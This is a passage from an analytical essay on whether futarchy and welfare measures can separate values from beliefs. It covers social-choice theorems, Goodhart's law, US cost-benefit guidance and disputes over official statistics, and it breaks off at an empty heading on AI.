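A better study would measure values and predictions separately. Researchers could measure each participant's trade-off between equality and efficiency without mentioning the policy, by having them divide money, as Fisman and colleagues did. They could then ask participants to forecast many consequences of one policy, including how well officials would run it, and pay them for accuracy. Payment would give people a reason to report what they expect instead of what suits their side.

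The researchers would then give a random half of the participants strong evidence about those consequences. Some months later, they would ask everyone about the policy again and repeat the forecasts and the division of money. If the evidence had changed how people divided the money, Caplan would be right that facts can change values. If it had changed their forecasts but not their support for the policy, Hanson's pessimism would look justified.

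With these data, researchers could estimate how many people would change sides if everyone made the same forecasts, and how many would if everyone had the same inequality aversion. As the two voters show, the same person might count in both groups, so researchers should report the numbers separately. They should also choose policies at random from everything a government decides in a year, including decisions that no party disputes. If shared forecasts produced broad agreement on most of those policies, a legislature could use a rough proxy to judge the ones people agreed on and debate values only on the rest.

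## Whether values and beliefs can be settled by separate procedures

Futarchy leaves disagreements about values to elected representatives and disagreements about facts to traders. Hanson said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that democracy aggregates both values and information, and that he wanted to change how it aggregates information but "leave the value part alone". Cowen doubted that values and beliefs can be separated so easily. A theorem from 1979 makes that doubt precise by showing that if a group combines its members' values and beliefs separately, it will sometimes reject a policy that every member wants, unless it takes all its beliefs from one person.

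### Hylland and Zeckhauser's theorem

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, tried to extend the standard theory of rational choice, in which a person picks the option with the highest expected value, from individuals to groups. They imposed four conditions:

- The group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs.
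- The group's values depend only on its members' values.
- If all the members hold the same belief, the group holds it too.
- If every member prefers one option to another, so does the group (the Pareto principle).

They proved that the only rules for combining beliefs that meet all four conditions are dictatorial ones, under which the group always adopts one particular member's beliefs.

Suppose a policy will lead to either x or y. Alice wants x, Bob wants y, and each thinks the outcome they want has a 90 per cent chance.

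| | Value of x | Value of y | Probability of x | Expected value of policy | Value of status quo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Bob | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Both want the policy. But averaging their values gives x and y a score of 0.5 each, so the policy is worth 0.5 to the group whatever probability it uses, and the group keeps the status quo.

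The same example shows roughly why the theorem holds. When people's beliefs agree, Harsanyi's theorem makes the group's values a weighted sum of theirs, and under the second condition those weights can't change when beliefs do. Give Alice's values a weight of w and Bob's 1 − w, and let p be the group's probability for x. The policy then scores

pw + (1 − p)(1 − w)

Alice and Bob would both prefer the policy to any status quo worth less than 0.9 to each of them, so the Pareto principle requires this score to be at least 0.9. The principle also requires p to be between 0.1 and 0.9. If Alice and Bob both wanted x, each would value the policy somewhere in that range, so the group would have to as well. The group's probabilities can't depend on what Alice and Bob want, so the same limits on p apply when they want different things.

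Within those limits, the score reaches 0.9 in only two cases. Either p is 0.9 and w is 1, and the group uses Alice's beliefs and values, or p is 0.1 and w is 0, and it uses Bob's. In the first case, w stays at 1 when Alice and Bob change their minds about the facts, and a similar calculation shows that the group must also use Alice's new probability.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

Most replies to the theorem give up part of the Pareto principle. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997), Mongin calls unanimity "spurious" when people prefer the same option for conflicting reasons. In his example, an international organisation offers to build a bridge between a poor, traditional country and its rich neighbour. Some of the poor country's people expect the bridge to bring in many foreign goods and techniques, and hope these will end a way of life they consider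 backward. The rest expect a little extra trade and convenience, and hope their way of life will survive. Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin argues that the organisation shouldn't treat this as a reason to build it.

He thinks that a preference matters little apart from the reasons behind it. A planner who looks at the reasons finds that they conflict, and the Pareto principle offers no way to choose between them. The planner may still decide to build the bridge, but would have to side with one group about what the bridge will do and whether that would be good. Such cases are easy to find, because in the standard theory, if two people assign different probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite orders, they will agree for opposite reasons on infinitely many choices.

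Alice and Bob's policy has a more concrete defect. Only one of them can get the outcome they want, so the policy will leave one with 1 and the other with 0, whereas the status quo would give each 0.6. Whether x or y happens, the sum, product and minimum are all lower under the policy. Anyone who uses one of those welfare functions can therefore reject it without taking a view on the facts.

Mongin extends the argument to cases where nobody disagrees about the facts. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and also make poor people's lives more convenient. One group values the first effect at 3 and the second at −1, while the other values them at −1 and 3. Each group gains 2 overall and supports the bridge, but Mongin still considers their agreement spurious. This seems too strict, because each group will get what it expected and still be glad of the bridge. His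 standard would also disqualify much ordinary political agreement, such as that among Lindblom's officials, who support a sales tax for different reasons.

### Averaging values and beliefs separately

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, apply the Pareto principle only when everyone agrees how likely each result of each option is. If everyone is indifferent between two such options, the group must be too. They use a duel to explain the restriction. Two gentlemen each value winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and dying at −5, so each will fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is more than 5 in 6. Their true chances can't add up to more than 1, so they both want to fight only because their beliefs conflict.

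They proved that a group meets this condition exactly when its values are a weighted sum of its members' values and its probabilities are a weighted sum of its members' probabilities. The part about values is Harsanyi's theorem again. The part about beliefs is more surprising, since the condition applies only to events whose probabilities people agree on. The proof starts with events that everyone considers 50 per cent likely. Everyone is indifferent between betting on such an event and betting against it, so the group must be indifferent too, which means it also gives the event a probability of 50 per cent. With some technical assumptions, this determines the form of the group's probabilities for every other event.

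Separate averaging is therefore possible. With equal weights, the group rejects Alice and Bob's policy, which the restricted principle allows because the two disagree about the probability of x. In 1968 the decision theorist Howard Raiffa described a similar conflict, in which every expert on a panel prefers one option but their averaged values and probabilities favour another. He thought the averages gave the right answer.

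The weights on values and beliefs can also differ, so a group could count everyone's values equally but give some members' beliefs more influence. The theorem doesn't determine either set of weights, and without further conditions it allows one person to have all the weight.

Averaging probabilities has an awkward side effect, which Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, illustrates with a variant of the duel. The first gentleman wins if he is stronger, and the second wins if he is stronger or has a better weapon. They start with these probabilities:

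| | First is stronger | Second is stronger | Second has a better weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gentleman | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Second gentleman | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Both then learn that the second gentleman has no better weapon. If the group starts from the averages, drops the third case and rescales the others, the first gentleman's chance of winning is 0.50/0.60, or 83 per cent. If each gentleman drops the third case and rescales his own probabilities before the group averages them, the chance is 72 per cent.

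The difference can change the decision. In this variant the second gentleman doesn't mind dying, and the averaged values are 0.5 if the first wins, −2 if the second wins and 0 if they don't fight. A duel is worth 0.08 to the group if the first gentleman's chance of winning is 83 per cent, and −0.19 if it is 72 per cent. The group's choice therefore depends on whether it hears the news before or after it averages, and somebody who controlled the timing could exploit that.

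Dietrich's solution averages values in the ordinary way but combines beliefs geometrically. With two equally weighted people, the group multiplies their probabilities for each case, takes the square root, and rescales the results so they add to 1. The first gentleman's chance then comes to about 80 per cent in either order. Dietrich proves that, under mild conditions, this is the only kind of method that lets a group both choose by expected value and learn from evidence in the standard way.

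In return, the group has to give up more of the Pareto principle. Dietrich applies it only when people agree on every probability, including those that don't directly affect the choice, because people can agree on one probability as a result of conflicting beliefs about others. For example, people might all expect leaving the European Union to harm Britain's economy, some because they believe government advisers said so and were right, and others because they believe the advisers denied it and were wrong. Unlike ordinary averaging, geometric averaging can also change the group's probabilities when somebody merely divides one case into two.

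### Investors and trustees

Geometric averaging can even override a forecast that everyone shares. Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, describes an investment that returns ten times its cost if two independent events both happen, and nothing otherwise. One partner gives the first event a 90 per cent chance and the second 10 per cent, and the other partner does the reverse. Both put the chance of success at 9 per cent and expect to get back 90 cents for each dollar, so neither wants to invest.

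But if they combine their views event by event, each event gets a probability of 50 per cent. The chance of success is then 25 per cent, and the expected return is $2.50 for each dollar. Geometric averaging over the four possible combinations of events also gives 25 per cent, while ordinary averaging gives 9 per cent.

Nehring thinks the right choice depends on whose money it is. If the partners are investing their own money and will share the profits, they should decline. Reasonable people can disagree even after hearing each other's views, so the disagreement doesn't prove that either partner is irrational. People also have some right to make mistakes with their own money. If they are instead trustees of a fund for a child, these reasons are much weaker. The trustees' own wishes don't matter in themselves, and their opinions matter only as evidence about what would be good for the child,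 so they could reasonably act on the 25 per cent.

Nehring acknowledges an odd consequence. If the first partner is the only trustee and the second just gives an opinion, the trustee should decline to invest. But if both partners are trustees, they should invest, even though everyone has the same information in both cases. Nehring concludes that a group can have beliefs that differ from those of every member. Someone who thinks the child's interests should settle the matter may find it hard to see why the number of trustees makes a difference.

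The distinction still helps with Alice and Bob. There is a fairly strong case for letting them take the gamble if they are the only people the policy affects. But if they are legislators, they are more like the trustees, because most of the people who will live with x or y are not in the legislature. A legislature therefore has less reason than a pair of business partners to insist on the Pareto principle for its own members, so the theorem should concern legislatures less.

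### What the theorem means for a betting market

A market price combines traders' beliefs, but it also depends on how much money each trader has. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if the policy leads to x, and another pays $1 if it leads to y. Alice thinks the probability of x is 90%, and Bob thinks it is 10%. Each spends that percentage of their money on x tickets and the rest on y tickets, as traders would if they wanted to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth. If Alice has $300 and Bob has $100, she spends $270 on x tickets and he spends $10. That is $280 of the $400 they spend in total, so an x ticket costs 70 cents. If Alice has $100 and Bob has $300, it costs 30 cents.

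The swap could change the policy. Say the legislature's measure gives x a score of 0.8, y 0.3 and the status quo 0.6. At a price of 70 cents, the policy's expected score is 0.65, and the government adopts it. At 30 cents, the expected score is 0.45, and the government rejects it, even though nobody's beliefs or values have changed. Traders who predict badly tend to lose their money, which should improve prices over time, but people can be rich for reasons unrelated to forecasting.

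The theorem still applies to futarchy even though traders' wealth affects the price, because the price depends only on their beliefs as long as each trader's wealth stays the same. If the traders are also the voters, the group will still sometimes have to overrule a preference they all share. If the rules let anyone bet, as Hanson suggests they might, the traders may be different people from the voters. The voters could then all expect one result while the price implied another, so the government would also fail to respect their unanimous beliefs.

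Hanson would probably accept this. He thinks the public is often wrong, so he wants society to "formally defer to betting markets on matters of fact". When voters agree for opposite reasons, as Alice and Bob do, overruling them is a smaller loss than it sounds. But futarchy would also overrule voters who share the same values and the same forecast if traders with more money disagreed with them, which would be justified only if the traders knew better.

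Sometimes there are good reasons to overrule a shared forecast. Mongin imagines an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Suppose a tenth are white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back, and an observer asks them how likely it is that the total number of white balls drawn is even. Someone who drew a white ball answers 10 per cent, because the total is even only if the other ball is white too. If both people answer 10 per cent, the observer can infer that both balls were white, so the total is certainly even. Averaging their answers would give 10 per cent. Attentive traders could do better, because someone who drew a white ball and found nobody willing to pay more than 10 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the total is even could infer that the other person had also drawn white.

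If Alice and Bob also believe the market price, the conflict disappears. At 70 cents, Alice expects 0.7 from the policy and Bob expects 0.3. Bob now prefers the status quo, so a group that rejects the policy no longer overrules them both. Hanson notes that in theory rational people shouldn't knowingly disagree about facts, a result he credits to Robert Aumann's 1976 work. He adds that people do so anyway, and that the public often rejects expert opinions it knows about. A law can make the government use the price, but Alice and Bob may still believe their own forecasts and want the policy.

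### Giving more weight to better predictors

A group can keep the whole Pareto principle if it stops treating values and beliefs separately. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) studies an agent, such as a robot or a company, that acts for people who differ in both. In its example, two people own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half the cake at 20 and all of it at 30. The first is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, and the second is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour, but both prefer, to an even split, that the robot give the whole cake to the first person if it is red and to the second if it is green. Each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this arrangement and only 20 from an even split.

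A robot with fixed weights on the two people's values can't follow this plan, because its choice doesn't depend on the colour. If the first person's weight is below one-third, the robot gives the whole cake to the second person, and if it is above two-thirds, the robot gives it all to the first. In between, the robot splits the cake.

Critch and Russell prove that, to satisfy the Pareto principle, the agent must judge each person's prospects by that person's own beliefs. It must also multiply each person's starting weight by the probability that their original beliefs gave to what the agent has since observed. If the weights start out equal, a red cake changes them to 9 to 1, and a second observation that favoured the same person as strongly would change them to 81 to 1. When people share the same beliefs, the weights never change, and the result reduces to Harsanyi's theorem. Such an agent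 would adopt the policy that Alice and Bob both want, because it would calculate the policy's value to Alice using her probabilities and its value to Bob using his.

A betting market does something similar with money. If Alice starts with $300 and x happens, her x tickets pay about $386 and Bob's pay about $14. Her share of their money rises from 75 to 96 per cent, which gives her more influence over the next price. Under futarchy, though, only the legislature can change anyone's welfare weight, so accurate predictions don't affect it.

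Letting the weights shift makes sense for people negotiating a contract. Critch and Russell hope it could persuade two countries to share a powerful AI system when they might otherwise race to build their own, though the country that lost the bet would still have to keep to the agreement. Shifting the weights is harder to defend when a government does it to its citizens. Someone who wrongly believed that a factory was harmless might have their health count for less because of the mistake.

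The robot's owners have the same problem as Alice and Bob. Each expects 27, but one of them will get nothing, and the total will be 30, whereas an even split would have given them 40. A government that accepted such a contract for its citizens would, like Nehring's trustees, be risking other people's welfare on its own forecasts.

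## Whether a proxy stays accepted once decisions depend on it

People may tolerate a measure of welfare as a statistic but turn against it once officials use it to decide who gets what. It may become a poor guide to welfare when somebody optimises it, or powerful people may start to fight over how officials define and collect it. The first problem is known as Goodhart's law, after a 1975 remark about monetary policy by the British economist Charles Goodhart. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised it as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

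### Choosing the highest score

Suppose a government must choose one of 100 policies. Their true effects on welfare are normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The government sees only a score for each policy, which is the true effect plus an independent error with the same distribution.

Variances add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning policy scores about 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.5. Welfare and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average each accounts for half of any given score. The winner's expected true welfare is therefore only about 1.8.

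A true welfare of 1.8 is still a good result, about 70 per cent of the 2.5 that a government could get if it observed welfare directly. Choosing among 10,000 policies would raise expected true welfare to 2.7. But voters who were promised 3.5 got 1.8, and they can expect a similar disappointment every time, even if everyone is honest, so a sensible government would halve the scores before announcing them.

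Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call cases like this "benign". They also prove that, among options above a threshold, the correlation between the measure and the goal falls towards zero as the threshold rises. A government could use such a measure to shortlist good policies, but would learn very little from it about which was best.

All this depends on large errors being extremely rare. Under a normal distribution, an error of 10 is far less likely than an error of 5 combined with a true effect of 5, so a policy that scores 10 is probably very good. Suppose instead that one policy in a hundred contains a gross mistake, such as a forgotten cost, that adds 20 to its score. Among 100 policies, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one contains such a mistake. If so, a policy with the mistake will score highest, but on average it will be hardly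 better than a policy picked at random.

When a proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are not so rare, looking at more policies turns up ever larger errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the gain from selecting on the proxy can then disappear completely. If the error is independent of welfare and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected welfare of options that score above a threshold on the proxy falls back to the average as the threshold rises. If the error is independent but light-tailed, expected welfare rises without limit, as long as welfare itself has no upper bound. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) warns that, with thick-tailed errors, a measure that correlates at 0.9 with the goal may be unsafe for selecting any group smaller than roughly the top half.

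Kwa and colleagues also examined two scoring models that developers use to train language models. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, which is reassuring, but the researchers doubted that the errors were independent of quality. Errors are even less likely to be independent in politics, because people who propose policies will look for policies that score better than they deserve.

Futarchy offers some protection against errors in measuring GDP+, Hanson's measure of national welfare. Traders can't price an error that nobody can foresee, so purely random errors wouldn't favour one policy over another. But foreseeable errors would, and Hanson concedes that traders would support a policy that increased the gap between measured and real welfare just as readily as one that increased welfare. He replies that companies have the same problem when they pay managers and sales staff by results,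 and often seem to cope.

### What the measure leaves out

Some of the foreseeable errors come from leaving out things people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021; first presented in 2020) analyses the case where a person cares about several attributes of the world but asks a machine to maximise a score that depends on only some of them.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100. An even division gives 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the machine maximises only revenue and engagement, it gets about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1.

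The general theorem is more alarming, but it needs several conditions:

- The person wants more of every attribute, and limited resources eventually force a trade-off between them.
- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to do severe harm.
- The score never changes, and the machine raises it as far as it can.

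Whichever attributes are in the score, the person's utility then eventually ends up below any given level, provided the omitted attribute can fall far enough. The second condition holds, for instance, if each attribute contributes separately to utility and to resource use, each extra unit of an attribute uses at least some minimum amount of resources, and the benefit per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows.

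A government is unlikely to meet the last condition, because legislators can amend a measure that is doing harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that utility rises if the person keeps updating the score to cover the attributes that currently matter most, as long as the machine wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with the updates. Forbidding the machine to alter any attribute the score omits also works, but someone then has to know what all those attributes are.

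But their model has only one person, who knows which attributes matter most. Legislators with rival welfare functions would disagree about that, so every update would reopen the dispute about values.

A measure can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that must pass through an intermediate step to reach its goal. Suppose reaching the goal is worth 100 but takes 50 days each time, an average of 2 a day. If the proxy also gives 5 a day for staying at the intermediate step, the agent will stay there forever. Including income in a measure of welfare because it helps people get other things carries a similar risk.

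Hanson would deal with omissions by adding more to the measure. Teachers paid by test scores may neglect everything else, and adding vaguer measures of good teaching would make their pay unpredictable, which teachers dislike. Hanson argues that traders mind risk much less, so GDP+ can include anything important, even if the available figures are noisy. This deals with the noise, but each addition still needs a welfare weight.

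### Protecting GDP+ from the people it affects

Even a well-designed measure needs somebody to collect the figures, and that person can be bribed or bullied. Hanson would have several agencies measure the same thing and use the median. If three agencies report 0.60, 0.61 and 0.75, GDP+ is 0.61, and whoever corrupted the third agency has gained very little. This requires little agreement about values, because the agencies only apply a definition that the legislature has chosen. But the agencies must be independent of one another, because a president who can dismiss the heads of all three can move the median as easily as a single agency's figure.

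Hanson thinks traders would seldom profit by corrupting the figures to influence a decision. They would have to commit to falsifying the figures if the decision went one way but not the other, and convince other traders of this without alerting the authorities. That seems right about traders, but a government that wants good news before an election has a reason to falsify the figures even if it doesn't trade.

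A policy can also change what the agencies record. If a law moves elderly care from unpaid relatives to paid staff, GDP rises even if the care is no better. Hanson would stop markets from approving policies that substantially change how welfare is measured, and leave those to the legislature. Somebody would have to decide which policies these were. People who value family care and people who value paid work could easily disagree about whether the care law was a real gain.

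The courts would have similar difficulty identifying terms that are really policies, such as the one for the road. Hanson's test is whether a term seems too direct an attempt to impose a policy justified by other measurable outcomes. The road is an easy case because people want roads for travel and trade. A term that protects battlefields is harder. Sagoff's student thought the country owed this protection to the soldiers, whatever visitors got out of it. A judge who agreed with her would treat the term as a value, while one who thought battlefields were for visitors would treat it as a policy.

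Hanson's last safeguard is a veto on proposals that exploit mistakes in the definition of welfare. A second market estimates how a proposal would affect welfare as the legislature will define it at a later date, perhaps in a year. If traders clearly expect the proposal to reduce welfare under the later definition, it fails. They could stop a policy that exploited an oversight, provided they expected legislators to correct the oversight by that date.

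This veto brings future disagreements about values into present decisions, though it doesn't require any agreement about values now. Suppose the legislature uses the sum of incomes, and traders are sure that an election will soon replace it with the minimum income. In the four-option example, a move from D to A raises both the sum and the minimum, so it passes. A move from B to A raises the sum from 114 to 132 but lowers the minimum from 20 to 12, so the market vetoes it. The veto works like Sen's intersection method with two admissible functions, this year's and next year's. If power changed hands often, many disputed policies would never pass.

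### Income weights in American cost-benefit analysis

The United States has recently been through a dispute of this kind. Circular A-4 is the White House's guidance to federal agencies on assessing regulations. From 2003 to 2023, under presidents of both parties, agencies generally added up dollars without asking whose they were. In the Office of Management and Budget's *Circular A-4* (2023), officials allowed agencies to use welfare weights based on income:

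weight = (group's median income / national median income)^−1.4

This is the weight from the standard family with an inequality aversion of 1.4, scaled so that a group on the median income has a weight of 1. For changes from the status quo, D, the weights are 3.7 for Group 1, 1 for Group 2 and 0.28 for Group 3.

| Change from D | Unweighted total | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|
| To A | +23 | +11 |
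| To B | +5 | +37 |
| To C | −9 | +47 |

The weights move C from failing the test to first place. They are best suited to small changes, because a group's weight doesn't fall as the group becomes richer. A planner who applied the same aversion of 1.4 to the final incomes would choose B.

Viscusi (2024), in *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's*, calculated that the formula gave American households on $25,000 a year a weight of 4.7 and those on $400,000 a weight of 0.10. If each household's house was worth a year's income, protecting a $25,000 house from fire would count as a benefit of $116,400, and protecting a $1 million house would count as a benefit of $27,000. Viscusi thought that giving the poorer owner cash instead would cost less and leave them better off.

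The weights were optional, and agencies that used them also had to publish the traditional totals. Officials exempted reductions in the risk of death from the weighting because agencies already valued every life equally, regardless of income. Even so, all the past presidents of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis signed a letter opposing the weights.

Each side presented its own position as the neutral one. The Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, said the new guidance corrected "a clear empirical flaw". CPAC, a conservative organisation, called the weights "subjective". Both were partly right. Whether an extra dollar matters less to a rich person is partly a question of fact, but a government also has to decide to add up welfare across people, and evidence can't settle whether it should. The Office of Management and Budget pointed out that every total uses weights, and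 that adding up dollars gives each person's dollar the same weight.

Viscusi had predicted that any Republican or centrist Democratic administration would drop the weights. In an executive order of 31 January 2025, President Trump told officials to revoke the 2023 circular and bring back the 2003 version (*Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, 2025). According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the 2023 version had begun applying to new proposals only in March 2024, and the office rescinded it in February 2025. In April, the office's director also restored the 1992 version of the companion guidance on federal programmes (Vought, 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*).

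The January order also required the total cost of new regulations that fiscal year to be "significantly less than zero", counting savings from repeals but not the benefits of the rules. This requirement may have mattered more, because an agency could use welfare weights that everyone accepted and still be unable to issue a rule.

### The price of a tonne of carbon

Circular A-4 also covers whose losses count and how heavily to discount future effects. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023), the 2003 version directs agencies to focus on effects on American citizens and residents and to report foreign effects separately. That version uses discount rates of 3 and 7 per cent. In 2023 officials expanded the guidance on counting effects abroad and, according to the National Law Review, adopted a rate of 2 per cent, falling to 1.1 per cent for effects in the late 2160s. A loss a century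 from now counts for about 120 times as much at a constant 2 per cent as at 7 per cent.

These choices have a large effect on the social cost of carbon, the estimated damage in dollars from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Federal agencies have used these values:

| Year | Dollars per tonne | Discount rate | Damage counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 21 | 3% | Worldwide |
| 2016 | 50 | 3% | Worldwide |
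| 2017 | 7 | 3% | United States |
| 2017 | 1 | 7% | United States |
| 2021 | 51 | 3% | Worldwide |
| 2023 | 190 | 2% | Worldwide |

The first value is for emissions in 2010, in 2007 dollars. The others are for emissions in 2020, in 2018 or 2020 dollars.

The fall from 50 to 7 came from ignoring damage abroad, and the further fall to 1 came from the higher discount rate. Climate science had hardly changed. The rise from 51 to 190 came partly from science, because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted newer models of climate and damage. At a discount rate of 2.5 per cent, the estimate rose from 76 in 2021 to 120 in 2023, which gives a rough idea of how much the new models contributed. Most of the remaining difference comes from the discount rate.

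In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the group of agencies that had produced most of the earlier estimates. In May the White House told agencies to stop putting a dollar value on greenhouse gas emissions unless the law plainly required it. In a cost-benefit total, leaving out a value has the same effect as setting it to zero. In 2008 a federal appeals court rejected fuel-economy rules partly because officials had given no value to cutting carbon emissions.

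The people who do the calculation can change too. Chemnick (2025), in *White House wrote half of EPA's cost-benefit analysis for climate rule rollback*, reported that White House staff bypassed the EPA's career economists and wrote almost half of the agency's analysis of a proposal to end climate rules for cars and trucks.

Some people would reject any such total, however carefully officials calculated it. In *Cost-benefit Analysis as Policy and as Dialectics*, Hsu considers the objection that "welfarism is just another value", alongside liberty and equality. Hsu still defends cost-benefit analysis, because a government has to weigh conflicting values somehow. Hsu suggests paying unmasked shoppers to wear masks, to learn how much they mind wearing them, but expects many of the people whose values the experiment would measure to condemn it.

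### Dismissing the head of a statistics agency

People can also dispute a measure even when they agree on what it should count. On 1 August 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which produces the main American employment figures, reported that employers had added 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. President Trump dismissed the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day and claimed, without evidence, that the figures were rigged. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed commissioner in his first term, called the dismissal groundless.

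The bureau revises its monthly figures because it first publishes them before all the employers in its survey have replied. In September 2025 it estimated that its survey-based count of jobs for March of that year had been about 911,000 too high. Most of that error built up under President Biden, while the early figures for May and June made Trump's record look better than it was. Errors that favoured both presidents are hard to reconcile with a plot against one of them.

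No one in this dispute disagreed about what counts as a job. Ordinary sampling error gave the president something to criticise, and his power over the commissioner let him act on that criticism. Hanson's median would have helped only if the heads of the other agencies had been harder to dismiss than the commissioner. If the figure had also determined which policies became law, as GDP+ would, a president would have had even more reason to want a friendly commissioner.

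### Why inflation targets have lasted

Inflation targets have done much better. New Zealand adopted the first formal one in 1990, and many other countries followed. Britain has had a target of 2 per cent since December 2003, and governments kept it even after inflation reached 11.1 per cent in October 2022. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, adopted 2 per cent in 2012 and reaffirmed it in August 2025, after the country's worst inflation in about forty years. Trump spent much of 2025 attacking the bank's officials and demanding lower interest rates, but he paid little attention to the target.

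One reason an inflation target stays accepted is that few people would benefit for long from a different one. Unexpected inflation helps borrowers at lenders' expense, but lenders who expect 4 per cent inflation can charge more interest. Most economists also believe that higher inflation can't keep unemployment down permanently. By contrast, a rich household would lose influence in every analysis that used the income weights in Circular A-4.

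Central banks also aim for a fixed target of 2 per cent inflation rather than maximising anything. Once they reach it, they have no reason to push further, so they avoid much of the danger that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe. They can also miss the target without abandoning it. In Britain, the governor of the Bank of England writes a public letter of explanation if inflation is more than one percentage point from the target. People can compare the monthly figure with the prices they pay, which nobody can do with estimates of climate damage in 2160.

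That last check doesn't stop a determined government. In 2007 Argentina's government replaced the official in charge of its consumer price index, and for years afterwards the published inflation rate was often less than half of private estimates. A lower figure reduced what the government owed on bonds linked to the index, though Argentina had no formal inflation target at the time. Many people switched to the private estimates.

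New Zealand's experience suggests that the inflation target is the part of a monetary objective most likely to last. The country's target range for inflation has been 1 to 3 per cent since 2002. In 2018 a Labour-led government told the central bank to support employment as well, and in 2023 a National-led government removed that instruction, but neither changed the range. Hanson's formula for monetary policy would require legislators to set an exact weight on unemployment against inflation, which is much closer to the employment instruction that these governments added and then removed.

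## Who may set the objective, and what would justify it

New Zealand's main parties disagreed about whether the central bank should support employment, but neither doubted that an elected government could give the bank its instructions. People often accept an objective they would have voted against if they accept the authority of whoever chose it. Optimising an objective can't give anyone the authority to choose it. Laufer and colleagues imagine a board deciding how to use a company's earnings. A board with no union members might put investors first and pay dividends, while one with union members might spend more on wages. Either decision could be optimal for the objective that board chose, but that doesn't give an employee with no representative on the board a reason to accept it.

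### Four kinds of justification

In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), Waldron argues that a majority vote has authority because it gives each person's judgement the same weight and doesn't require anyone to pretend to agree with the result. Suppose a legislature adopts the sum of incomes as its objective, and the country moves to option A. A citizen who cares only about the poorest group can still think the choice unjust. But overriding it would mean giving their own judgement more weight than their neighbours', which they would need to justify.

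The argument works only for people who had a vote. An American figure for the social cost of carbon also affects foreigners and people not yet born, who had no vote. The argument also assumes the legislators knew what they were voting on. If technical staff chose a welfare weight that no representative ever discussed, no majority has really endorsed it, even if a statute authorised the model that contains it.

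In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls looked for principles that people with different outlooks could endorse for their own reasons, and he called such agreement an overlapping consensus. One person may support religious freedom because they think God has no use for forced belief, and another because they think adults should choose how to live. Rawls distinguished this from a truce, because neither person would withdraw their support if their side became strong enough to impose its view.

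Such a consensus probably couldn't cover a whole welfare function. Rawls's constitutional essentials included the basic liberties and a social minimum sufficient to meet people's basic needs. He left out his own principle favouring the worst off, partly because it is harder to agree on. In the four-option example, a minimum of 15 would leave open the choice between B and C. An overlapping consensus therefore seems better suited to constraints than to objectives, though people would still have to agree on the level of the minimum.

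In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein observes that judges often agree on how to decide a case without agreeing on a theory that explains why. The losing side then loses one decision without being told that its whole outlook is wrong. Sum voters and minimum voters might accept B in this way, though that wouldn't commit them to an objective for later decisions. Sunstein has also defended cost-benefit analysis as something that people with different theories can support, since it makes officials notice costs and risks they would otherwise overlook. That is a good reason to do the calculation, but it gives much less support for letting the total decide.

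In *Well-Being Policy: What Standard of Well-Being?* (2015), the philosophers Daniel Haybron and Valerie Tiberius argue that a government promoting well-being should go by each person's own view of what makes their life go well, whichever philosophical theory of well-being is correct. They mean people's values rather than their passing wants, so cheaper cigarettes needn't count as a benefit to a smoker who values health more. This would help a planner judge how well each group fares under A, but two people could accept all of those judgements and still disagree about whether to choose A, B or C. The approach also leaves out what mattered to Sagoff's student at Gettysburg, because she had made no claim about her own life.

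These proposals mostly answer different questions. Deferring to people's own values helps measure each person's welfare, and an overlapping consensus can support limits on what a government may do to anyone. Agreement on particular cases can settle some decisions directly. When people still disagree about how to weigh one person's gain against another's, the best available justification for an objective is probably Waldron's, which requires a vote.

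### Applying these ideas to AI

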